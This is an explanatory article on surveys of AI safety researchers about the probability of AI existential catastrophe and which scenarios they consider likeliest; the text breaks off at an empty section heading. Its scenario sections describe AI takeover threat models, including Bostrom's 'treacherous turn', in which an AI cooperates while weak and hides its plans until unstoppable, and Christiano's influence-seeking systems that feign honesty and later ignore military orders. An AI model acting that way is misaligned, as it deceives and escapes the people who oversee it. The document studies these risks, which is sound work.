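# Surveys of AI safety researchers on existential catastrophe scenarios since 2020

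## What do these surveys ask, and whom?

Since 2020, a handful of surveys have asked people who work on AI safety how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential). A few have also asked how it would happen. The main surveys each had fewer than 200 participants, and several of the people who ran these surveys belong to the community they were surveying.

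Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call the field AI existential safety and define it as work to prevent AI from posing risks morally at least as grave as human extinction. The field is young. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Much of the work concerns alignment. An AI system is aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, institution or group, and misaligned otherwise.

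### Who counts as a safety researcher

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so each organiser has had to choose whom to contact. The field is usually divided into technical researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and governance or strategy researchers, who study the laws, institutions and rivalries that shape how companies and states build and use AI.

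Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) sent the 2020 survey reported in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to 135 researchers. Most worked at one of about a dozen organisations, including MIRI, FHI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and some were independent. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Rob Bensinger (2021) wanted responses from anyone who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work in the past. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote directly to its research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and had contacts at five other organisations pass the questions on. Respondents classified themselves by ticking a box for technical safety research, a box for governance or strategy, both, or neither.

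These criteria select slightly different people. Clarke and colleagues sought researchers who had taken time to form their own views on existential risk. In the comments on his own results, Bensinger guessed that their criterion would include more people who had spent a day on a careful forecast but worked mainly on something else, such as biosecurity. He guessed that his would include more alignment researchers who had given forecasting little thought.

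Later organisers drew the line elsewhere again:

- The think tank Rethink Priorities, for its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, approached 229 people whom it believed to know about AI governance from a "longtermist" angle, that is, with an eye to the very long-run future.
- The company AE Studio took whoever answered Berg's *Survey for alignment researchers* (2024), a call that it posted on community forums. About 125 people did, according to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.
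- Euan McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 experts, choosing them for seniority and variety of opinion, and also for being easy to track down.
- The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, polled their own attendees.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) differs from the other surveys in that only some of its participants were AI specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two groups of recruits: superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and domain experts, who specialize in one of the risks at issue. Two analysts used applicants' publications and work history to decide who counted as a domain expert, and a third settled disagreements. About 30 of the experts who answered the AI questions were specialists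 in AI.

Some surveys ask machine learning researchers in general, but many of those researchers have never studied whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and got 111 replies. Of these respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name, and a third knew as little about the alignment problem. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share sub-goals, such as self-preservation, and it underlies several of the standard accounts of how AI could take over. If a survey asked these researchers to divide a probability among detailed takeover scenarios, their answers would mostly be guesses.

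Pooling respondents can hide disagreement between academics and safety researchers. When Field's survey asked whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, academics averaged 3.27 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while safety researchers averaged 1.57. Safety researchers made up only 9.3% of the respondents, so their average is a rough estimate and has little effect on the average for the whole sample.

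Surveys of safety researchers alone are subject to selection bias. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander pointed out that these researchers built careers on the belief that AI might be dangerous, while people who found the arguments silly went into other work. McLean concedes that his interviewees were all at least partly persuaded that AI poses an existential risk. Broader surveys have a similar problem, since researchers who think the whole subject is silly may not respond. A figure from safety researchers is therefore poor evidence of what a neutral panel would conclude, though much better evidence of how far insiders agree with one another.

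### Extinction, existential catastrophe and disempowerment

Extinction means that no humans remain. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over their future, whether or not they survive. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

Suppose AI systems come to run every government and company. They keep eight billion people healthy and entertained, but never again let them decide anything important. This is disempowerment without extinction. It is also an existential catastrophe if the future people lost was drastically better than the one they got. Now suppose people instead deliberately hand control to successors who carry on their values. Humans have still given up control permanently, but it is far from clear that anything of great value has been lost.

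Survey organisers have defined these ideas differently. Clarke and colleagues took their definition of existential catastrophe from a 2013 paper by Bostrom. It covers both the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and its survival with permanently and drastically worse prospects for a good future. Taken literally, "Earth-originating intelligent life" covers more than humanity, since an AI civilisation would also have originated on Earth.

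The organisers also defined "due to AI" broadly, counting any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader asked whether this included a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented, had someone built one by then. The organisers replied that they did mean to include such cases and should have made that clear in the instructions. One respondent remembered being unsure about this.

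The tournament's organisers instead defined outcomes by how many people die or survive. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the threshold for extinction as a human population below 5,000, and for a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* doubts that anything in recorded history would qualify as a catastrophe, because even the Black Death, which killed about a fifth of the world's people, took decades. Under these definitions, a war that killed 15% of humanity in three years would be a catastrophe even if the survivors rebuilt everything. The well-fed captivity described above would not count as catastrophe or extinction.

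If a catastrophe is defined by a headcount, a judge can later say whether it occurred. The institute found that broader definitions make this harder when it prepared a follow-up project with 22 participants. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes that project. The institute first wanted to stay close to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Josh Rosenberg of the institute, posting as Jhrosenberg, recalled that after several interviews with experts, the team still struggled to find satisfying criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" and struggled even more with destroyed potential.

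### How likely, and by which route?

How likely an AI catastrophe is and what would cause it are separate questions, and a respondent can be confident about one but have no idea about the other. The probability a respondent gives for a catastrophe is unconditional, meaning it does not assume that one happens. To say what would cause it, the respondent assumes that a catastrophe has occurred and divides 100% among the ways it could have happened, which the field calls scenarios or threat models. Each share is a conditional probability.

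Take an invented respondent who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She also thinks that, if one occurs, there is a 50% chance that misaligned AI systems seized control. Her probability that both things happen is half of 20%:

P(catastrophe by takeover) = P(catastrophe) × P(takeover | catastrophe) = 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, or 10%

In probability notation, the vertical bar means "given". A researcher who puts the overall risk at 20% and a colleague who puts it at 2% might both give takeover a 50% share of that risk. Their answers about scenarios would be identical, but the first researcher's probability of a catastrophe through takeover would be 10% and the colleague's would be 1%.

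This matters when shares change over time. If her overall estimate rises to 40% while the share for takeover falls to 25%, the product is still 10%. Someone looking only at the shares would miss that she considers takeover as likely as before and other scenarios more likely.

In the main surveys, only Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to divide the risk numerically among scenarios. They offered five, ranging from a single hostile superintelligence to a war between humans that AI made worse, plus an "other" option, and also asked for the overall risk. Bensinger asked only how likely a drastically worse future was from each of two causes: too little technical safety research, and AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. These causes overlap, so a respondent could consistently put 60% on each, and the answers are not shares of the total risk. McLean asked respondents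 to describe the most likely route to catastrophe in their own words.

### Means, medians and spread

Suppose five people put the risk at 1%, 4%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The mean is the sum of their answers divided by five, which is 25%. The median is the middle answer when they are ranked, which is 10%. Four of the five answers are below the mean. If the highest answer had been 30% instead of 90%, the mean would have dropped to 13% and the median would have stayed at 10%.

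The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers, from the one a quarter of the way up the sorted list to the one three quarters of the way up. Here it runs from 4% to 20%, a width of 16 percentage points. Like the median, it is unaffected by how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. This is useful if the 90% answer was a typing error, but it loses information if the respondent had good reason for it.

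Median shares can be misleading. If three respondents each give 80% to a different one of three scenarios and 10% to each of the others, the median share for every scenario is 10%, and the medians add up to 30% even though each person's answers add up to 100%. A reader who saw only the medians might think the respondents found all three scenarios about equally likely, although none of them did.

### The main surveys and their dates

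People often call the survey by Clarke and colleagues the 2021 survey because they posted its results on 8 June 2021, but the answers date from August 2020. That makes them about nine months older than the answers Bensinger collected, even though he published first. His results were up by 1 June, according to a note in his *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*. The tournament's participants made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the institute didn't publish the forecasts until the following summer.

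| Survey | Fieldwork | Published | Group surveyed | Respondents | Type of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 scenario survey (Clarke and colleagues) | August 2020 | June 2021 | Safety and governance researchers | 75 of 135 | Probability of catastrophe; share of each scenario if one occurs |
| May 2021 survey (Bensinger) | 3–26 May 2021 | June 2021 | People working on long-term AI risk | 44 of about 117 | Probability of a drastically worse future, for two causes |
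| Tournament, or XPT (Forecasting Research Institute) | June–October 2022 | July 2023 | Superforecasters and domain experts | 169, about 30 of them AI experts | Probability of AI catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| AI governance survey (Rethink Priorities) | October–November 2022 | 2023 | People with knowledge of longtermist AI governance | 107 of 229 | Probability of catastrophe; views on policy goals |
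| Expert interviews (McLean) | March 2023–February 2024 | May 2024 | AI safety experts | 17 | Open questions, including the likeliest route to catastrophe; best-guess probability |
| Alignment researcher survey (AE Studio) | From February 2024 | May 2024 | Alignment researchers who answered a forum post | About 125 | Agreement with statements, on a five-point scale |
| 2026 summit survey | February 2026 | 2026 | Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security | 59 | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100; where resources should go |

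## What did the 2020 survey find about which scenarios are likeliest?

No scenario came out clearly ahead. In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability that each of five scenarios was the cause. The median estimates were between 10% and 12.5% for each scenario, and 20% for the catch-all option "other". Individual researchers disagreed a great deal, though, and most had little confidence in their own estimates.

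### How the survey worked

The earliest accounts of how AI could destroy humanity's future came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. By 2020 critics had attacked those accounts and others had proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts. Clarke and colleagues thought it was no longer clear which scenarios experts believed. They wanted to help researchers choose which scenarios to study further and help people in the field understand each other's disagreements.

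The organisers sent an online survey to 135 researchers, and 75 (56%) replied. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), a list of expert surveys on the subject, notes that the aim was to find out which scenarios researchers consider likely, not to estimate the overall risk. The organisers also asked about the overall risk, a kind of question earlier surveys had already covered, and the median answer was about 10%.

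The five scenarios were the ones that had featured most in earlier discussions. Each came with a short description and a reference to a text explaining it. Some respondents must have known these texts very well, because the organisers surveyed FHI, where Bostrom and another of the writers worked, and the funder Open Philanthropy, where a third worked. To discourage guessing, the organisers asked people not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. They also asked them to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 6.

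### The five scenarios

In the scenario that the organisers named "Superintelligence", a single AI system has goals hostile to humanity and quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world. The future then contains very little of what people value. The name comes from Bostrom's 2014 book. An outline of the book's reasoning, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, derives the takeover from three claims:

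- A superintelligent system would have the means to bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control.
- A system's intelligence does not determine its final goals, so a very intelligent system could want almost anything.
- Whatever it wanted, it would probably try to acquire as many physical resources as possible (an example of instrumental convergence).

In this scenario, the AI harms people because they depend on resources it could use for its goals, or because they are made of useful material. It doesn't need to hate anyone, so the word "hostile" in the survey's description is a little misleading.

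Bostrom argues that testing such a system before release could make its makers overconfident. He illustrates this with a story in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book. For years, driverless vehicles and military robots cause occasional accidents, but each smarter generation causes fewer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A group of researchers then develops a general AI in a closed test environment. Its behavior improves as its intelligence grows, so they let it out. But an AI with unwanted goals has a good reason to cooperate while it is weak, since its makers could still shut it down. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the point when such an AI becomes strong enough to stop cooperating and does so.

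The AI might not have planned this from the start. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it becomes smart enough to realize that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, and it hides the idea until nobody can stop it.

This scenario also requires AI to improve quickly, or other people would have time to react. Scott Alexander, in his account of the survey on Astral Codex Ten, suggests two ways AI could improve that fast. AI systems slightly better than humans might speed up AI research. Or much greater intelligence might turn out to be cheap, so that if $10,000 of computing power buys a system with an IQ of 100, $50,000 buys one with an IQ of 500.

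Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought failure would probably look different. His *What failure looks like* (2019) is a two-part story set in a world that has already deployed AI widely. The organisers made each part a separate option in the survey.

Part 1 is about goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error works well for raising a number, such as a company's profits, but much less well for goals that nobody can measure quickly, such as benefiting the company's customers. Machine learning widens this gap. In this scenario, as AI takes over more of society's work, the police get better at lowering the number of reported crimes, and eventually do so by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but advisers manipulate them into thinking their money still influences the world.

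For a while people notice these problems and fix the measures. Eventually the system becomes too complex for humans to reason about, and machines that pursue measurable targets take over the work of fixing it too. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they do get richer for a time. In the survey's version, humans "permanently lose some influence over the future".

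In part 2, AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake. Training searches through a huge number of ways of thinking and acting, and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would score well, because doing its job is a good way to gain trust and responsibility. If its trainers favour systems that seem honest, they only give it a reason to seem honest. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Training changes a system gradually, which gives some hope that it may learn roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

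These systems behave well for as long as good behaviour earns them influence. Meanwhile society comes to depend on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail. Their failures set off others, and the influence-seekers no longer gain anything by behaving well. People can rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but here they are left with powerful systems that they probably can't get rid of. Christiano also describes a version without any open catastrophe, in which military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

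In the fourth scenario, humans fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI. For details, the organisers referred respondents to *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda that lists great-power war among four sources of catastrophic risk. AI could give an advantage to whoever strikes first, shift power between states, or lead to new weapons, and any of these might tempt a great power to attack a rival before it is too late. AI could also make a crisis escalate faster than people can manage, starting a war that no one intended.

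An unintended war may not fit the survey's description of war, which gives the immediate cause as "the deliberate actions of humans". If two automated command systems escalated a border incident into a nuclear exchange before any leader made a decision, a respondent could reasonably have counted this as either war or "other".

The last scenario is intentional misuse outside such a war. The organisers cited Karnofsky, who argues in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI could speed up the development of enormously powerful technologies. In the hands of terrorists, authoritarians or others who want power, these could do almost unlimited and perhaps permanent damage. Alexander gives examples on Astral Codex Ten: terrorists might use AI to design biological weapons, a dictatorship might use it to predict and crush all dissent, or billionaires might use it to become a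 permanent ruling class.

Researchers had studied some of these scenarios in much more depth than others. Bostrom had written a book about one, while the misuse scenario was based on one paragraph of a post about philanthropy. The scenarios also overlap. Christiano expects part 2 to begin in a period of vulnerability such as a conflict between states, so a respondent imagining that story had to decide whether the war or the AI systems had caused the catastrophe. He also doesn't sharply distinguish systems that pursue a bad measure from systems that have stopped pursuing it altogether. He writes that if AI improves fast enough, he expects something closer to a single AI taking the world by surprise.

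### Similar medians, different opinions

The mean answers were also close together, at 15% to 18% for each of the five scenarios and 25% for "other". They were higher than the medians because a few respondents gave some scenarios very large shares. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent.

Most respondents to the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* thought some scenarios were likelier than others, but they disagreed about which. Of the respondents, 96% gave at least one scenario a share of 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three. If a respondent's six answers add up to 100% and three of them are no higher than 10%, the other three must total at least 70%.

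The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ran from 5% to 20%. This spread of 15 percentage points was the narrowest in the survey, and the widest was 31 points. The organisers also reported the mean absolute deviation (the average distance between the answers and their mean), which was 13 points for "Superintelligence" and between 9 and 18 points for all the options.

To make sense of these figures, they compared them with an extreme case. Imagine that the respondents had split evenly into six camps, each of them certain of a different option. For any one option, a sixth of the answers would be 100% and the rest 0%, which gives a mean of 16.7%. A sixth of the answers would then be 83.3 points from the mean and the rest 16.7 points from it:

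(1/6 × 83.3) + (5/6 × 16.7) ≈ 28 points

The actual deviations were between about a third and two thirds of this. Researchers disagreed a lot, but they were far from splitting into six groups, each certain of a different scenario.

When Bensinger asked whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another, Clarke posted the correlations and described them as weak. Clarke added that they might have been stronger if respondents had rated every scenario, including the ones they had hardly thought about.

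Scott Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that respondents in government and policy work were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, while those in technical work were somewhat more worried about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. He had some trouble reading the graphs in the full paper, but estimated that the gap was roughly the difference between 10% and 15%. People may learn most about the dangers closest to their work, or they may choose their work based on what already worries them. Either way, the ranking of the scenarios depends partly on how many people from each group the organisers invited.

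Alexander was surprised that war and misuse were not rated the most likely scenarios. He reasoned that even if the stranger scenarios are entirely correct, people could destroy themselves with more ordinary uses of AI before superintelligence arrives.

Respondents reported low confidence in their estimates. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0, meaning they had chosen their answers at random, to 6, meaning they were as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die.

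### Why the figures don't add up

The medians for the five scenarios and "other" add up to between 70% and 82.5%, because they leave out much of the probability that respondents gave to the scenarios they thought most likely.

Three of the five scenarios involve misaligned AI systems taking control: "Superintelligence" and the two parts of *What failure looks like*. Their separate medians add up to between 30% and 37.5%. But when Clarke and colleagues added up each respondent's answers for the three scenarios first, and then took the median of those totals, they got 50%. Three invented respondents show how both figures can be right:

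| Respondent | "Superintelligence" | Part 1 | Part 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

All three give half of the probability to misaligned AI, but they disagree about which version is likeliest. The medians for the separate scenarios add up to only 30%, because the scenario each person rates highest gets much lower estimates from the others. The right figure for how worried researchers were about misaligned AI in general is 50%, which means the median researcher gave as much probability to everything else.

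A later breakdown based on the full paper gives 16% to "Superintelligence", 18% to part 1, 16% to part 2, 26% to war and misuse together, and 25% to "other". It puts the total for the three misalignment scenarios at 49%. These figures appear to be means, since the breakdown describes the misalignment figures that way and 25% is the mean that Clarke and colleagues had already published for "other". Scaling up the medians to total 100% would give similar figures, with "other" between 24% and 29%.

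The 26% for war and misuse is harder to explain. If the mean for each of the five scenarios was at least 15%, war and misuse together should have at least 30%. The six means would then add up to at least 105%, which is too far above 100% to be a rounding error. The 26% was probably calculated by subtracting 49% and 25% from 100%.

Skipped questions may account for the mismatch. For example, if only 60 of the 75 respondents had thought about war long enough to give an estimate, and their answers averaged 16%, the published mean would be 16%. But if the other 15 had in effect given war 0%, its average share across all 75 would be only 12.8%.

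The choice between medians and means can change the conclusion. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, adds up the medians for war, misuse and "other" and reports that they covered around 40% of the probability. By the means in the later breakdown, the same three options got 51%. The second figure is better, since the medians don't add up to 100% in the first place. (Martin also dates the survey to 2019, a year too early.)

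### What went under "other"

Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind when they assigned probability to "other". Clarke and colleagues found that nobody had publicly written up most of these scenarios, and that the rest had received less attention than the five on the list.

Martin, who had access to all the descriptions, picks out several themes. Some respondents worried that societies would automate critical infrastructure and become fragile, or get locked into a dangerous path of development. Some expected values, institutions and human abilities to erode slowly. Others described superficially aligned AI systems that still cause harm nobody expected, or AI systems that run things without human oversight, as a bureaucracy might. Some scenarios involved a world that becomes too stable to ever escape a bad social order.

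Value erosion was already on Dafoe's list, as the fourth source of catastrophe. It happens when competition repeatedly forces people, companies or states to choose between what they value and what keeps them powerful, until little is left of their values. The organisers took war from the same list but did not offer value erosion as an option. A permanent bad order could have counted as misuse if a dictator had used AI to impose it. At least a few respondents used "other" for variations on the three misalignment scenarios, so the total share for misaligned AI should be somewhat higher than 50%.

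The 20% for "other" is therefore a mixture of new ideas, familiar ideas missing from the list, and versions of scenarios that were on it. It is good evidence that researchers found the list incomplete, but it doesn't show that they considered any single unlisted scenario likelier than the listed ones. The number of options on a list can also affect how people divide their probability.

### Too much AI or too little?

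Commenters on the results argued over the survey's broad definition of an AI catastrophe. The definition covered catastrophes that AI helps to cause, catastrophes that better use of AI would have prevented, and futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

One reader objected that this question covers both too much and too little use of AI, two problems that call for opposite responses. The reader argued that if experts say humanity has a 10% chance of getting AI right, it could follow that people should try to shut down all AI research, or that they should spend more on it.

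The organisers agreed that the definition covered both, but said combining them was reasonable because in either case humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by making different decisions about AI. They also said they only wanted to know what respondents thought had gone wrong, if something did, and had never meant to find out what people should do.

This is a fair answer to the complaint about policy, but the definition may still have affected the results, particularly for "other". The organisers meant to include a nuclear war that an aligned AI would have prevented. This doesn't fit their war scenario, which requires that developments in AI made the catastrophe possible, or any of the other four. Only respondents who thought of such cases would have counted them, and would have had to put them under "other". The organisers guessed that few people had such cases in mind and that the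 cases probably didn't distort the results much, though at least one respondent had been unsure about them.

Some readers tried to draw practical conclusions from the numbers. In 2023 Maxime Riche matched each scenario in the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* with a field of work that might prevent it. By this calculation, research on cooperation was half as important as research on the hardest alignment problems, a much smaller difference than many people in the field would have expected.

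Clarke doubted that the survey could support this because the respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and no field corresponds to exactly one scenario. For example, better cooperation might make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. Riche replied that uncertainty was a poor reason to ignore the survey unless someone had better information, and that the misalignment scenarios did not overlap much with war and misuse. Both replies are reasonable, but they don't fix the calculation. If work on cooperation reduces several risks at once, its value can't be estimated from the share of any one scenario.

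Clarke and colleagues drew the more modest conclusion that, because researchers disagreed so much and knew so little, someone should work out the neglected scenarios in more detail and look for new ones. They admitted that some earlier attempts had not resolved the disagreement, which might mean that progress is hard, but they thought people had made little effort so far.

The researchers listed the survey's limitations in a separate document, singled out the overlap between scenarios as a problem, and wrote that they would do many things differently if they ran it again. They published only a shortened version of the results and offered the full version to people who explained what they wanted it for. Outsiders therefore can't easily investigate puzzling results such as the 26% for war and misuse.

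### The decline of "Superintelligence"

In the survey, 69% of respondents also said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in AI safety or governance.

Clarke and colleagues offered two readings and warned against assuming the first. These researchers may have come to doubt the scenario's premises, such as the idea that AI will suddenly become far more capable. Or they may find the premises as plausible as ever, but now think it more likely that some other catastrophe will happen first.

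The second works because an early catastrophe can prevent a later one. Suppose a researcher believes that, if nothing else goes wrong, there is a 20% chance that a single superintelligent system will take over. She then concludes that there is a 25% chance of an AI-related war destroying civilisation before anyone can build such a system. Her estimate for the takeover drops to 15%, which is 20% of the remaining 75%, although she hasn't changed her mind about superintelligence.

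The timing gives this reading some support, because almost all the alternatives to "Superintelligence" had become prominent only in the four years or so before the survey. A researcher who entered the field in 2014 would have heard mostly about Bostrom's scenario, and as she learned of others, she would have had to shift some probability to them. But Bostrom's argument also drew criticism in those years, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

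The 69% also depends on memory, because the organisers asked people to recall what they had believed in their first year instead of comparing old answers with new ones. For some, that year was long before the survey, and people who know that opinion in their field has shifted may overestimate how much their own views changed. The figure also leaves out anyone who had lost interest in the subject and moved to other work. It is decent evidence that researchers who stayed in the field felt less sure of the classic scenario than they once had, but it does not measure how much their estimates fell.

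## Why did a May 2021 survey put the risk three times higher?

Bensinger probably got higher answers because he surveyed a different mix of people and asked them in a different way, but nobody has established how much each difference mattered. In his May 2021 survey, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that AI systems would go against the intentions of the people deploying them and leave the future drastically worse. Nine months earlier, the median in Clarke and colleagues' survey was 10% for any existential catastrophe due to AI.

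### A dispute over 5%

The survey grew out of an argument about a much lower estimate. Carlsmith (2021), in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from misaligned, power-seeking AI at about 5%. He held the figure loosely and gave 0.1% to 40% as his range of reasonable estimates. On 30 April, two days after the draft appeared, Bensinger objected in the comments that 5% meant 95% confidence that no such catastrophe would happen, which seemed to him far too confident.

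He also complained more broadly that people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, tended to publish the low end of what they believed about AI. One of his examples was the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 put the risk of a severe catastrophe within 100 years at 1% to 10%.

To show that specialists were more worried than this, Bensinger quoted a prediction he had written in September 2017. He expected at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), OpenAI and DeepMind to see a greater than 10% chance that researchers would fail to solve some technical safety problem and that the future would permanently lose a drastic amount of its value as a result.

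Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, asked the same day whether Bensinger wanted to bet on it. Carlsmith also doubted the prediction, at least for researchers outside MIRI, because it didn't fit well with what the specialists he consulted had told him. By 1 May Bensinger and Shah were discussing by email whether to check it with a survey, and Bensinger began sending one out on 3 May.

### What the two questions meant

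Bensinger had planned to survey only technical researchers and ask them one question. Shah suggested including strategy researchers and Open Philanthropy. Carl Shulman, another researcher who commented on the draft, proposed something like the second question. Both questions asked how likely the overall value of the future was to be "drastically less than it could have been", but they named different causes.

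In the research question, the cause was humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research. Bensinger explained in a note that respondents should compare our future with that of an otherwise similar world that made a huge effort, not with one in which God handed humanity a perfect program. They might imagine that people had learned to run human minds on computers, and that ten thousand top researchers used this technology to work on AI safety for 200 years of experienced time. All this would happen well before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can.

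In the misalignment question, the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Bensinger asked both questions because the answers could differ. Someone might believe that alignment is so hard that even the ten thousand researchers would probably fail. They would then give a high probability to misalignment, but a lower one to a loss that more research would have prevented.

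About 117 people received the survey, and 44 (38%) answered. The 117 is approximate, partly because the contact at CHAI gave a figure from memory. At OpenAI, the invitation went into a chat channel with 85 members, with a request that only people who met the description reply.

The median was 20% for the research question and 30% for the misalignment question, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Answers to both questions ranged from about 2% to 98%. These figures leave out one respondent who gave only ranges, 10% to 50% and 10% to 90%. Of the other 43 respondents, 29 gave the misalignment question the higher probability, nine gave both the same probability, and five gave the research question the higher one.

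### How differently people read them

The comments that Bensinger reproduced in *Existential risk from AI survey results* show that some of these gaps came from different readings of the questions. A researcher at OpenAI answered 15% to the research question and 30% to the other. This person imagined that the ten thousand researchers would give a blueprint to whoever was building AGI, and that the builders might ignore it. The respondent would have answered about 30% to the research question too if the researchers were going to build the system themselves, because their work would then prevent far more of the danger.

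A strategy researcher at FHI answered 10% and 50%. The 50% included futures in which nobody ever develops sufficiently advanced AI, because reaching anything close to the best possible future might require AI that does what people want. Few readers would call this misalignment. On the most plausible narrow reading of the question, the researcher would have said 15%.

Another respondent answered 10% to the research question and 5% to the misalignment question. This person reasoned that a massive research effort might also fix failures of cooperation between people or states, so the 10% included some of the risk from things like nuclear war and climate change. A fourth respondent pointed out that the people deploying an AI system might want something bad, in which case the future could be better if the system did something else. This respondent assumed that Bensinger meant harmful behaviour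 and answered 56% to the misalignment question, but would have answered 38% if taking the words literally.

Many respondents also said their numbers were unstable. One wrote that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could easily move the answers by tens of percentage points. Another had spent about three minutes on the questions, though many days on related ones. People who gave high probabilities left more comments of substance than people who gave low ones, so the published comments overrepresent the most worried respondents. Bensinger didn't know the reason for this difference.

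### The 2017 prediction

Bensinger tested his prediction with the research question, which was close to the claim he had written down in 2017. He counted only technical and strategy researchers who had named one of the five organisations, in practice four because nobody had named DeepMind. Of these 19 people, 11 (58%) gave a probability above 10%, compared with the 80% he had predicted. Among the technical researchers alone, 10 of 15 (67%) did.

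Bensinger thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but also that the result cast some doubt on his original claim. With a sample of only 19, the true share could have been anywhere from about a third to four fifths from sampling error alone.

The result also depends heavily on the word "above" in Bensinger's prediction. Five of the 19 respondents answered exactly 10%, so 16 (84%) gave a probability of at least 10%. His prediction was wrong as worded, but he was about right that most of these researchers wouldn't go below 10%. His opponents could cite the same five answers, since 10% also falls within the range that 80,000 Hours had published. All five MIRI respondents gave answers above 10%, compared with six of the other 14.

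### The total risk in the 2020 survey

Clarke and colleagues had asked for the total risk in three versions. Clarke posted the results in a reply to Bensinger, shortly before the main write-up appeared:

| Probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 10% | 23% |
| Within the next 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| At any time, with no further safety or governance work from three communities | 25% | 32% |

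The three communities were longtermists, effective altruists and rationalists (a mostly online community with a long-standing interest in AI risk). Astral Codex Ten, reporting the medians, describes the last version as a world without "a directed effort" to prevent catastrophe. The actual question was narrower, because people outside the three communities could still work on safety. Respondents, many of whom belonged to these communities, evidently expected their work to make a large difference. The median risk estimate is 15 percentage points lower when the work continues, and the mean is nine points lower.

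Bensinger's survey set no time limit, so the fair comparison is with the version of the 2020 question that covers any time. His misalignment question got a median of 30%, three times the 2020 median of 10%. The means are closer together, at 40% and 23%. Some respondents in 2020 must have given very high answers too, since the mean that year was more than twice the median.

The 2020 figures should have been higher than the May 2021 ones, as Clarke also wrote. If a future is drastically worse because AI systems went against people's intentions, which is what Bensinger asked about in 2021, it should also count as an existential catastrophe due to AI, which is what Clarke and colleagues asked about in 2020. Clarke and colleagues also counted catastrophes from war and misuse. A consistent respondent who put misalignment at 30%, and the chance of a catastrophe from war or misuse alone at 10%, would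 have given Bensinger 30% and Clarke and colleagues 40%.

After a rough adjustment, Bensinger's figure is six times as high as the 2020 one. In the 2020 scenario results, the median respondent gave half of the total probability to misaligned AI, and half of 10% is 5%. The calculation isn't exact, because multiplying two medians doesn't generally give the median of the products, and some respondents had put further kinds of misalignment under "other".

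### MIRI and the other organisations

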